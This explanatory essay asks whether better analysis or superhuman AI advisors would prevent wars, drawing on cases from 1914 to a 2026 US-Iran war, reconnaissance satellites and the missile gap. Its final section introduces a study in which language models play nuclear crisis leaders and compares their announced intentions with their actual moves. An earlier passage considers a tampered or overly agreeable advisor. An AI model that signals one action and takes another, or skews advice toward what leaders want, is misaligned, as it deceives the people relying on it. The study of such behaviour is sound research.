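Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is unusual because governments on the same side made opposite errors. The United States warned for months that Russia was preparing to attack and released intelligence to prove it, but France and Germany largely doubted the warning. The French chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, later said his services had expected conquering Ukraine to be so damaging to Russia that it would choose another option.

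The French correctly judged that an invasion would go badly for Russia, but wrongly expected Russia not to invade. American officials predicted the invasion but underestimated how hard it would be, telling members of Congress that Kyiv might fall within days. Each kept its two judgements consistent, since it made sense for Russia to attempt an easy invasion and avoid a disastrous one. A better advisor would have assessed the Ukrainian army's actual strength separately from Vladimir Putin's beliefs about it.

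Putin's own error was the most consequential. A study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found from captured documents and other evidence that Russia planned to complete its invasion of Ukraine in ten days and annex the country by August 2022. Public evidence cast doubt on that plan. In December 2021 about a third of Ukrainians told pollsters they would take up arms against an invasion, and Ukraine's army had been fighting in the east since 2014. Russia's security services also had many sources in Ukraine, but officials had strong reasons to tell Putin that Ukrainians would not resist.

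Without the error, the attack on Kyiv looks like a very bad bet. What Putin would have done instead depends on what he wanted. If his main concern was Ukraine's military ties with the West, as scholars such as John Mearsheimer argue, he might have kept his troops on the border and bargained. If he wanted to end Ukraine's independence, as others infer from his 2021 essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, he might have attacked only in the east, or prepared for a longer war. Russia went on fighting for years after it learned how hard Ukraine would resist, which favours the second view. The inference is imperfect, because a leader who would never have started a war he knew would be costly may still be unwilling to end one in apparent defeat.

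Better analysis in Washington could have changed events too. The United States expected Ukraine to collapse quickly, so it sent mostly light weapons before the invasion. An advisor that expected Ukraine to hold might have recommended heavier ones. These could have deterred Russia, but slow deliveries could have given it a reason to attack sooner.

### How the cases compare

These verdicts assume that leaders would have believed the advisors. They are judgements, and a historian could reasonably move several of them by one step.

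| War | Main error | Conflict left without it | Would better analysis have averted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914 | German leaders expected Britain to stay out | Austria's quarrel with Serbia, German fear of Russian growth | Perhaps; probably that summer, doubtfully for long |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Japan expected American will to fail | Oil, and Japanese troops in China | Probably not |
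| China and the United States, 1950 | Washington dismissed China's threat | Who should rule Korea | Probably, before American troops crossed the parallel |
| Falklands, 1982 | Argentina expected Britain not to fight | Sovereignty over the islands | Probably, at least in 1982 |
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | Iraq misjudged American will and strength | Iraqi debt, Saddam's fear of humiliation | Perhaps |
| Iraq, 2003 | Each side misread the other over weapons | American wish to remove Saddam, fear of rearmament | Perhaps |
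| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia expected little resistance | Ukraine's independence and its ties with the West | Perhaps; a smaller war may have replaced it |

In four of these crises, the most important fact was a decision the other government had not yet made. Britain was undecided in July 1914 and unprepared in March 1982, China was still arguing in early October 1950, and the United States had no settled policy on Kuwait in July 1990. The advisor would have had to predict how a government would react to a shock its own members had hardly thought about. Such a prediction may be easier than it sounds, because an invasion removes many of the reasons for indecision. Attacks on Belgium, the Falklands and Kuwait united governments that had been divided or inattentive.

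### Cuba, where the errors did not end in war

Before and during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides made errors as serious as any in the table. On 19 September American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but the first ones had already arrived. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought he could install them in secret and that President Kennedy would accept them once they were there. During the crisis, American officials believed there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island. There were about 42,000, with short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about. Kennedy's military chiefs were recommending air strikes and an invasion.

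The Cuban missile crisis did not lead to war. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in exchange for Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and his secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. Serious misperception is therefore not enough to cause a war. Both leaders feared nuclear war and had time to think, and there was a settlement both could accept.

Better analysis would have made the Cuban missile crisis safer in some respects. An advisor that suspected there were short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba would have strengthened the case against invasion. Better analysis might even have prevented the confrontation. In September 1962 Kennedy publicly warned that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba, when he did not think any were coming. Theodore Sorensen, one of his closest aides, later suggested that Kennedy might have drawn the line elsewhere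 if he had known what Khrushchev was doing.

Some of the danger in the Cuban missile crisis came from officers in the field, whom a leader's advisor could not have reached. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to use it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

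### Wars that left no record

A list of wars blamed on miscalculation contains only cases where analysis failed or nobody acted on it. When good analysis prevents a war, there may be nothing for historians to explain. John Röhl, a historian of imperial Germany, told Cambridge Blog that Europe came close to a general war in the winter of 1912. Germany had decided to support Austria-Hungary if it fought Russia over Serbia. On his account, the threat of British intervention deterred Germany on 8 December, and three days later the loss of German support dissuaded Austria from attacking. If Röhl is right, correct information about Britain prevented a general war in 1912. That strengthens the case that it could have done so again in July 1914, though it also shows that German leaders could receive the information and later discount it.

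Even a suspected success in preventing war can be impossible to confirm. In 1977 the British government secretly sent a submarine and two frigates to the South Atlantic because it feared Argentine action against the Falklands. No attack came, but the Franks Report found no evidence that Argentina ever knew about the ships, so they may have made no difference.

Some errors prevent wars, and a list of wars also leaves those out. In 1938 British leaders greatly overestimated the damage German bombers could do to London, which was one reason they gave way over Czechoslovakia. An accurate estimate would have made war that autumn more likely, whether or not an earlier war would have been better.

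Suppose, using invented figures, that in 100 crises a mistake would lead to war if nobody corrected it, and that existing staffs correct 70. Historians then find 30 wars caused by error. Counting only those wars, superhuman advisors who prevented half would reduce the total by 15. But suppose there were also 40 crises in which exaggerated fear kept the peace. If the advisors corrected half of those fears and war followed each time, there would be 20 new wars, for a net increase of five. The historical record gives a rough idea of how many crises are of the first kind, but almost no idea of how many are of the second.

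The six conflicts are also a biased sample of wars. They are here because people already blame them on miscalculation, so they should make better analysis look more useful than it would be in an average war. Most involve great powers with large archives, and the United States fought in four of them. Hindsight also distorts the verdicts. Levy cites evidence that people who know an outcome think it was more likely all along, and that considering alternatives only partly corrects this.

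The table lists seven wars, counting Iraq twice, of which two are rated as probably avoidable. Seven wars are too few to show how often better analysis would avert a war, even if they had been chosen at random. In a random sample with the same result, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all wars that better analysis would have averted would run from about 4 to 71 percent. Korea and the Falklands still make it likely that some wars have depended on errors a good analyst could have caught, and Japan shows that a government can go to war after its own analysts have told it that it will lose.

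## Would leaders act on better analysis?

The verdicts on past wars rest on the assumption that leaders would have believed their advisors. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. American intelligence agencies seem to have answered most of the important questions correctly beforehand, but President Trump went to war anyway.

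### What the agencies expected

In February 2026 the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, judged that neither limited airstrikes nor a long military campaign was likely to bring a new government to power in Iran. It expected this to hold even if the attackers killed Iran's leaders, because no opposition group was ready to take over. The assessment is classified, but Price and Jalonick (2026) reported it in *U.S. intel assessment*, citing two unnamed people. The press also reported that the CIA thought hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard might replace the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* (2026), the CIA did not present any outcome as certain.

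There is firmer evidence that officials had forecast how Iran would retaliate. On 18 March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agencies had long predicted Iran would probably use the Strait of Hormuz as leverage (The Washington Times, 2026). The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told the same hearing that Iran had specific plans to attack energy sites across the region. Both were testifying after the event and had reason to defend their agencies, but former officials remember the same forecast. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), first published in the New York Times, quotes Dennis Ross, an official in the Obama White House, who recalled that players in war games about Iran turned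 to the strait first "every single time".

| Question | Forecast | Evidence for the forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Iran's government fall? | Unlikely, even after a long campaign | Two unnamed sources | It was still in power in December |
| Who would follow Khamenei? | Possibly hardliners | Press reports about the CIA | Clerics chose his son Mojtaba, reputedly more hardline than his father |
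| Would Iran close the strait? | Likely | Public testimony and former officials | Shipping almost stopped within days |
| Would Iran attack Gulf states? | It had plans to hit energy sites there | Public testimony | It attacked at least 13 countries, the Gulf states most heavily |

Military planners did less well. They expected Iran to fill the strait with mines, which would have blocked its own tankers too. Iran relied mainly on cheap drones and missiles fired from the shore, so ships carrying Iranian oil kept sailing for weeks.

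### What the president said and did

The most detailed account of Trump's decision comes from the New York Times, but it describes closed meetings and cannot be checked against a public record. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented a four-part plan at the White House. According to a passage from the account reproduced in the blog post *Confederacy of Dunces* (2026), American officials thought two parts were achievable and the other two, which included installing a secular government, were "detached from reality". Ratcliffe called the regime-change scenarios "farcical". General Dan Caine, the president's top military adviser, set out the risks without recommending for or against war.

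Trump approved the strikes, which killed Khamenei on the first day. On 16 March, after Iran had attacked Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Kuwait, he claimed that "nobody" had predicted those attacks. Two days later, Gabbard and Ratcliffe contradicted him in testimony that showed the agencies had forecast them. Both refused to say what they had told Trump, so their testimony doesn't show whether he had heard the forecasts.

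The war has lasted far longer than the few weeks the administration suggested. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 17 June Trump signed a memorandum with Iran that was meant to reopen the strait. Curlee and Tabatabai (2026) note in *Fighting While Talking* that the memorandum committed Iran only to its "best efforts" to let ships pass safely. Washington read this as a path to an open waterway, while Tehran read it as recognition of its control. The agreement collapsed within about three weeks, and heavy exchanges of fire followed until early August.

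At the start of December there was still no settlement. The US navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was reporting that ships had struck mines in the strait. Gulf producers' oil exports in November were about 80 percent of their prewar level (IBTimes UK, *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*), and about two-thirds of that oil went through the strait in American-protected convoys. On 1 December Trump said he was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (The Korea Times, *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran*, 2026). Three days later a senior Iranian official said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions.

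### Why he went ahead

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026) argues that the agencies gave a clear warning and Trump discarded it. It calls this "permission capture", meaning that a president values the people who make action sound easy over those who complicate it. RUSI's commentary similarly argues that intelligence helped greatly in carrying out the attack but had very little influence on the decision to attack. The CIA had reportedly pinpointed where Khamenei would be, and the chance to kill him decided the timing. If this explanation is right, a superhuman advisor could make war more likely, because a leader might use its help in finding targets and ignore its forecast of what would follow.

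Toft (2026) blames overconfidence. In January 2026 American forces had captured Venezuela's president with little difficulty, and oil prices had barely moved during Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. She argues that leaders assume the next operation will go like their latest success. An advisor could do more about this kind of error by explaining why the earlier evidence did not apply. Iran had backed down over the Strait of Hormuz after a secret American warning in 2011, and had left it open when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, but on both occasions restraint could still protect its leaders. In 2026 the attackers killed Khamenei and Trump called for the government to fall, so the survivors had much less to lose by closing the strait. Toft doubts that more information would have been enough, because she thinks American officials failed to imagine the war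 from Tehran's side. An advisor that could play Tehran's part convincingly might help there too.

Trump may also have understood the risks and chosen to accept them. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who defended the decision, said Iran was rebuilding its defences and its missile stockpile. If Iran was weak but would soon recover, the United States had the usual motive for preventive war. Ynet's *How Trump decided to strike Iran as aides dismissed Netanyahu's regime change*, a summary of the New York Times account, says that Trump set aside the regime-change scenarios while backing the strikes. He may therefore have agreed with his agencies about regime change, on which their warning was bluntest.

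An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose a government values the damage it can do to a rival's forces at 30 and a change of regime at another 100, and expects losses of 35 from the war. If the chance of regime change is 10 percent, war is worth 30 + 10 − 35 = 5, so the government attacks even though it thinks the regime will very likely survive. Now suppose its advisor points out a 50 percent chance that the rival will close a strait, which would add 40 to the losses. War is then worth 5 − 20 = −15, so the government doesn't attack. Even without the strait, the advisor could change the decision by showing that the chance of regime change was below 5 percent, but repeating that it was unlikely would not be enough.

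The intelligence agencies' findings gave less support to the nuclear version of the gamble. In March 2025 they concluded that Iran had not decided to build a nuclear weapon (Kelanic 2026, *A security dilemma made worse*). Gabbard testified a year later that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium after the June 2025 strikes. A president could still have feared that Iran would build a weapon within five years, and no advisor could have ruled that out.

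American preparations suggest that the Trump administration expected to handle Iran's response fairly easily. RUSI's commentary argues that an administration expecting wide retaliation would have moved more air defences to the Gulf beforehand and avoided alienating the European allies it later asked for help. The White House replies that it was prepared for anything Iran might do, and that American forces destroyed more than 40 mine-laying vessels. On balance, Trump seems more likely to have underestimated the harm Iran could do than to have gambled with a full understanding of the risks.

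### Leaders who want a war for other reasons

Motivated bias may also have played a part. Jervis saw a sign of it when beliefs all favour the same policy but have no logical connection. According to the New York Times, Trump may have expected Iran's government to fall before it could close the strait. Some of his officials thought closing it would be "economic suicide" for Iran, and the administration seemed to expect allies to help reopen it. Each belief made an attack look safer, and none follows from the others. Different people may have held them for ordinary reasons, so this is only weak evidence of bias. But if the desire to attack came first, a new belief might have replaced any that an advisor disproved.

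A leader can also see the facts clearly and still want a war that would be bad for his country. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli call a leader biased if he stands to gain more from a war, relative to what he risks, than his country does. They find that if neither leader is biased and agreements are binding, some payment from one side to the other can always prevent war, but if the bias is strong enough, no payment can.

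In the first 100-point example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning, each side's cost was 10, and any split that gave A between 50 and 70 could keep the peace. Suppose both leaders take a share of the gains four times as large as their share of the costs. A cost of 10 to the country then counts as only 2.5 to each leader, so the range shrinks to between 57.5 and 62.5. A deal is now impossible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.05, rather than 1.2. Biased leaders therefore need more accurate advice to stay at peace. If A's leader also expects victory to bring him glory worth 10, which no treaty would bring, he values war at 0.6 × 110 − 2.5 = 63.5. B's leader will concede at most 62.5, so no split is acceptable to both, however good their advisors are.

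Citizens may even prefer a biased leader. Jackson and Morelli find that when one country can pay another to keep the peace, at least one of the two countries will choose a biased leader, because that leader bargains harder.

George Downs and David Rocke described a related problem in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Voters can discourage reckless wars by removing leaders who lose them, but this gives a leader whose war is already going badly little reason to stop. Suppose he will keep office only if he wins, and has a 20 percent chance of winning if he fights on. Victory is worth 60 to his country and further fighting does 50 worth of damage, so fighting on is worth 0.2 × 60 − 50 = −38 to the country, but it is the leader's only chance of staying in office. If an advisor lowers the estimate to 5 percent, the country has more reason to settle, but the leader's choice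 doesn't change.

Something like this may be prolonging the war with Iran. Each government has learned a great deal in nine months of fighting about what the other can do and endure, yet they still have not settled. Curlee and Tabatabai write that the war has made the Revolutionary Guard more dominant in Tehran. Ordinary Iranians, however, have seen consumer prices rise 85.8 percent in a year, according to The Times of Israel's *'Break the blockade'*. Curlee and Tabatabai also thought Netanyahu had an electoral reason to keep fighting until Israel voted in October. Trump seemed to have an electoral reason to end the war, since the American public opposed it and midterm elections were approaching. These motives are inferences from circumstances, and each leader could have believed he was serving his country.

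### Choosing advisors who agree

Leaders choose who advises them, and advisers notice what happens to colleagues who bring bad news. In 2025 Gabbard fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's claims about Venezuelan immigrants. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency also lost his post after his agency's leaked assessment contradicted the president about the June strikes on Iran. The council still produced an unwelcome forecast in February 2026, but people closer to the president may have been more careful. The Nightly's *All the President's men*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that few in his inner circle spoke against military action.

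The people who buy and maintain an AI advisor have careers to protect, even though the advisor does not. They could replace a system that kept annoying the president, or train it to be more agreeable. A leader could also consult several advisors until one gave him the answer he wanted. Suppose each of five advisors has a 10 percent chance of wrongly endorsing a disastrous war, and their errors are independent. If the leader attacks as soon as any one of them approves, he has about a 41 percent chance of getting approval. He could get a similar result from a single advisor by rewording his question until he liked the answer.

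A leader who wants a war can also skip the question of whether to fight and ask only how to win, and a loyal advisor will tell him. RUSI's commentary notes that Trump recently praised the CIA for its covert operations, not its analysis.

### A more persuasive advisor

A superhuman advisor might persuade a leader where human officials fail, because it argues better. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But calling off a war is very different from giving to charity. A president who has publicly threatened an enemy has much more to lose by changing his mind than a donor does, and other people are trying to persuade him at the same time.

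A leader's trust in an advisor may matter more than the advisor's eloquence. Ratcliffe testified that Trump receives up to 15 intelligence briefings a week, so the agencies had plenty of chances to make their case. But Price and Jalonick note that he has often dismissed their findings as politically motivated. An AI advisor might escape that suspicion if it had a long record of correct forecasts on everyday matters, which a leader could check. But the leader might still decide that whoever trained it belonged to the other party. Even justified trust would not have been enough in Tokyo in 1941, where leaders chose war despite the War Ministry's own pessimistic estimates.

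Bad advice can also be persuasive. Suppose a leader's own judgement about whether to fight is right 60 percent of the time and his advisor's is right 90 percent of the time. If he follows the advisor in half of his decisions, he is right 75 percent of the time. If the advisor is persuasive enough that he always follows it, he is right 90 percent of the time. But if somebody has tampered with the advisor so that it is right only 40 percent of the time, following it in half of his decisions makes him right 50 percent of the time, and always following it lowers that to 40 percent. Netanyahu's presentation helped to win Trump over even though American officials rejected much of it. Allies, generals and arms companies could make more persuasive presentations with their own superhuman advisors.

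If a leader wants a war for his own reasons, a loyal advisor has no cause to talk him out of it, and it might instead use its persuasive skill to write speeches that win over his cabinet, the legislature and the public.

Others could act on good analysis if they could see it. Just Security proposes that Congress should routinely receive a record of what the agencies had assessed before any use of force, including their doubts and disagreements, so that members can compare it with the president's later claims. A legislature could demand the same record from an AI advisor, which would make it harder for a leader to hide an unwelcome forecast or deny that anyone had made it. But the current War Powers Resolution allows a president to notify Congress after forces have entered combat, and by then a surprise attack like the one on 28 February would have started the war.

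## Did earlier gains in what states can see make war less likely?

Nobody can yet test superhuman advisors on real rivals, but reconnaissance satellites have already greatly improved what governments know about each other. If better information prevents wars, these satellites should have prevented some. In the late 1950s the United States could photograph the Soviet interior only by flying aircraft over it, which was illegal and dangerous. By the end of 1961 it had satellite pictures of much of the country.

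### Satellites and serious disputes

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) tested whether reconnaissance satellites made conflict less likely, using data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They recorded which states had satellites and which became involved in militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between governments, and focused on disputes with high casualties. They wrote for the Lowy Institute that states with satellites were significantly less likely to be attacked in a major dispute. The result held when they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

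"Significantly" means only that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and Early and Gartzke don't say how large the effect is in their articles for general readers. Their study covers pairs of states in which one or both had satellites, but in those articles they describe only how satellites protect their owner. That would not show that two owners are safer from each other, which is the case closest to both rivals having superhuman advisors.

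Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks difficult. A country can expel a spy it discovers, but it can do little about a satellite, even when it knows the satellite is watching. An attacker therefore expects the other side to see its preparations, and a state that trusts its satellites has less reason to strike first out of fear. Early and Gartzke accept that satellites also help attackers, but they argue that an advantage everyone can see usually leads the weaker side to make concessions.

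Satellite pictures did not prevent the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq had been buying them from France, which stopped selling them after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this gave the United States a temporary monopoly on satellite pictures, which revealed a great deal about Iraq's forces and plans. Iraq still refused to leave Kuwait, and the monopoly helped the United States win the war.

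### Who owns satellites

States that own satellites differ from other states in ways that could produce the same result. At first only the two superpowers had them, but in 2018 38 countries had reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites, according to a US Air Force report cited by Wilson (2021). The early owners were mostly large or rich, and several had nuclear weapons, which Early and Gartzke do not include in the factors they list in their summary.

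Suppose satellites have no effect on whether a state is attacked. Suppose also that a nuclear-armed state has a 0.2 percent chance of suffering a serious attack each year, and any other state has a 1 percent chance. If 80 percent of satellite owners have nuclear weapons but only 2 percent of other states do, owners will suffer attacks in 0.36 percent of years and non-owners in 0.98 percent. Satellites would appear to cut the risk by almost two-thirds. Controlling for general military power would remove only part of this apparent effect, because nuclear weapons deter attacks far more than their share of a country's budget suggests.

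The bias could also run the other way, because threatened states may be more likely to acquire satellites. Japan started its satellite programme after North Korea fired a missile over it in 1998. If this pattern is common, satellite owners would face a higher risk of attack than average to begin with, and the data would understate how much satellites protect them.

Commercial satellite imagery offers a fairer comparison, because after about 2000 states could buy it without being able to launch satellites. Writing in Good Authority, Early and Gartzke say a limited test suggests that access to this imagery also reduces aggression. Their data cover only about ten years of commercial imagery, and much else changed in that decade.

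They wrote that article in January 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, and suggested that the loss of surprise might make Putin hesitate. They also said that satellites show what a state is doing but not why. After the invasion, they wrote in 360info that Putin had made no effort to hide the threat and had used it to press demands, so many observers thought he was bluffing. They argued that a deterrent that generally works will sometimes fail, and that one war cannot refute a claim about averages. But the satellite pictures that ruled out a surprise were as consistent with a bluff as with an invasion.

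### The missile gap

Satellites did correct one dangerous error, the American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and that autumn it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that mass production of the missiles had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, reports that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact. By the 1960 presidential campaign the American press was crediting the Soviets with hundreds of launchers, as an intelligence official recalls in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. Kennedy was by then blaming the Eisenhower administration for a "missile gap".

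Parkinson and Potter compare the forecasts that American intelligence agencies issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The agencies argued over the same evidence. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as half a million construction workers, but they found no trace of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American spying was missing it. A working group went through about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. In August 1960, forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 launchers (the Army and Navy) to 700 (the Air Force). Parkinson and Potter note that each service's dissent suited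 its own interests.

That same month a satellite called Corona returned its first usable film. Its next successful flight, in December, photographed a missile site, and the pictures improved in 1961. Other evidence came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, who said in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. A missile that exploded on its launch pad in October 1960 turned out to be a new model, which suggested that the Soviets might not build many of the old one.

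In June 1961 the joint estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September it was 10 to 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). American intelligence now had good coverage of just over half the areas where the missiles were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes. Suppose each complex had eight launchers and an even chance of being found. A force of 200 launchers would mean 25 complexes, and the chance of finding five or fewer of them would be about 0.2 percent. The search could therefore rule out a huge force without covering the whole country. It was much weaker evidence against the Air Force's claim, by then about 50 launchers, because a force that size would have about six complexes, and finding only five of them would be no surprise.

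### Did the correction calm the rivalry?

Washington chose to tell Moscow what it had learned. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Time, which called the speech the administration's sternest warning yet, reported that Kennedy had approved it. Gilpatric later told WGBH that the administration wanted to reassure its allies and show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak. A letter in the National Library of Medicine sums up the message as "we know what you have". According to the letter, American officials also gave the same information to NATO governments, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of them.

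The Soviets had always known how few missiles they had. From Gilpatric's speech they learned that the Americans knew it too, which ended a bluff that had made the Soviet Union look like an equal. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, the Soviet defence minister brought forward a speech so that he could reply two days later. On 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, Khrushchev had already dropped his deadline for a settlement over Berlin, so Gilpatric's speech cannot explain that retreat.

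The American discovery that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles may help to explain why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. According to the September estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. Missiles of this kind could reach much of the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev planned to put about 40 launchers there, in addition to the 38 that could already reach the United States from Soviet territory. Historians disagree about whether he cared more about adding these launchers or about protecting Cuba from invasion. The shortage of long-range missiles was real whatever Washington believed, but it mattered less to him while Americans thought he had hundreds.

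The longer Soviet build-up is weaker evidence that exposure did harm, because most of the early growth would probably have happened without Gilpatric's speech. A later State Department document contains an estimate of 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, more than 50 times the number three years earlier. But the Soviets had been developing a better missile since about 1958, so the September 1961 estimate had already predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, a range that included the actual figure of 91.

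The correction did not entirely calm Washington either. The American Prospect (1994) describes planning for a nuclear first strike in July 1961, when American leaders were beginning to see how far ahead they were. In September Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, studied how a small surprise attack might destroy the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. Kennedy never ordered such an attack, but the study would have made little sense to anyone who believed in the missile gap.

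The United States also kept building missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that it would not have built so many if it had known more about the forces the Soviets were planning. Satellites could show him the missiles that existed, but he had been preparing for the missiles the Soviets might have several years later.

In *Cold War in Space*, Muszyński-Sulima (2023) takes a more favourable view of satellites over the whole Cold War, arguing that they ended the severe intelligence shortage of its early years. That seems right for the decades after 1962, when both superpowers had satellites and could use them to check arms treaties. In the first two years of satellite intelligence, the benefits were one-sided. The Soviets gained less from satellites anyway, since they could learn a lot about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings. Two equally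 good advisors might also help their states unequally, because the one facing the more secretive government has more to find out.

### Openness during a crisis

In a 1999 article summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied what happens when rivals can see into each other's politics. They chose seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, in which they judged that neither side wanted war, yet four ended in war. Openness often made matters worse, though its effect in 1914 was unclear, and in one crisis secrecy seems to have helped the two sides de-escalate.

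Before the war of June 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's noisy public debate. The press stressed the most warlike statements and the divisions over how to respond. Nasser could find support there for whatever he already believed, and he decided he could safely prolong the crisis. In 1898, when Britain and France both claimed territory on the upper Nile, newspapers in each country printed unauthorised threats and played down conciliatory remarks. Finel and Lord think the crisis might never have arisen without this publicity. The two governments avoided war because they negotiated in secret and France accepted a humiliating defeat.

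Seven crises are too few for a general rule, and the selection leaves out disputes that openness settled before they became crises. A superhuman advisor should handle noise well. It could have told Nasser which Israeli statements carried authority and which were posturing, but it could have done much less about newspapers that made it embarrassing for a government to back down.

*Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) argues from India's dealings with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965 that a state's own bureaucracy can garble what it is trying to tell a rival. An advisor in Delhi might have noticed that India was sending mixed messages, but an advisor in Beijing could have recognised the confusion without knowing which message to believe.

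International bodies sometimes supply information to both sides. Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2005 manuscript of his 2007 book) studies four United Nations peacekeeping missions and the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage crises after 1814. The Concert modestly increased what governments knew, but this helped mainly by making threats more effective. For example, on 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia, which were claiming Poland and Saxony. Britain's foreign secretary told the Tsar about it the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. In two other crises, better information only made it clear that the powers disagreed.

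The peacekeeping missions had mixed results. In Cyprus, each side was so suspicious that UN reports sometimes failed to convince it that the other was repairing a fortification rather than strengthening it. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already knew so much about each other that inspectors could add little. The UN did much better in Cambodia, where some voters feared that the pencils in polling booths contained radio beacons. UN broadcasts helped calm such rumours, and turnout reached 90 percent. Lindley concludes that outside information works best where people know little and are not too biased to believe it. Great powers with large intelligence services seldom know so little about their rivals, and their leaders may be too biased to believe what they are told.

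According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, Lord later warned in a book that learning more about other states' forces may reveal their weakness and encourage stronger states to attack. The first-strike studies of 1961 fit that warning, although no attack followed.

### From counting missiles to giving advice

A satellite photograph is easier to share than a forecast. In 1986 American and French satellite pictures of Chernobyl appeared on the news, and viewers could see the damaged reactor. Outsiders have no similar evidence to look at when an advisor claims that a rival will back down. *AI prediction services and risks of war* cites the satellite study as weak support for the idea that better prediction reduces war, but warns that each country may trust only its own system, much as people took political sides over models of the pandemic. Forecasts also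 may not deter attackers the way satellites do, because an attacker knows that satellites will photograph its tanks but may not know that a rival's advisor has guessed its plan.

Unlike satellites, advisors could also argue for a policy. In 1960 the Air Force, the Army and the CIA each defended its own missile forecast. If each had had its own superhuman advisor, the president might have heard several brilliant but incompatible arguments.

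The missile gap also suggests what better reasoning could have achieved without better pictures. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviets had carried out only 15 missile tests since November, fewer than the 20 to 30 it had expected. It correctly concluded that they were not running a crash programme. But it still expected them to deploy the missile they were testing, as did the agencies the following February. None of them knew that Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of that model. A superhuman advisor would probably have given a wider range and a lower central figure, but it probably could not have arrived at four launchers without a photograph or a spy.

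## How do current AI models behave as crisis advisors?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are the closest thing to a strategic advisor that researchers can test today. None meets the definition of a superhuman advisor, but experimenters can set one against another in an invented crisis and read their reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) did this with three models, which played leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models made the decisions themselves rather than advising a human, so his games test how well two capable systems understand each other and how they act on that understanding.

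### Saying one thing and doing another

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other had a much larger army and a leader known for taking risks.

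On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and how far it could believe its rival, then forecast the rival's next action. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, without seeing the rival's choice. This let Payne compare every announcement with the action that followed, and every forecast with what the rival did. The models picked from 30 described options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. He did not show them the scores. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make a choice more drastic, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

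In the table, "close" means within 50 points.

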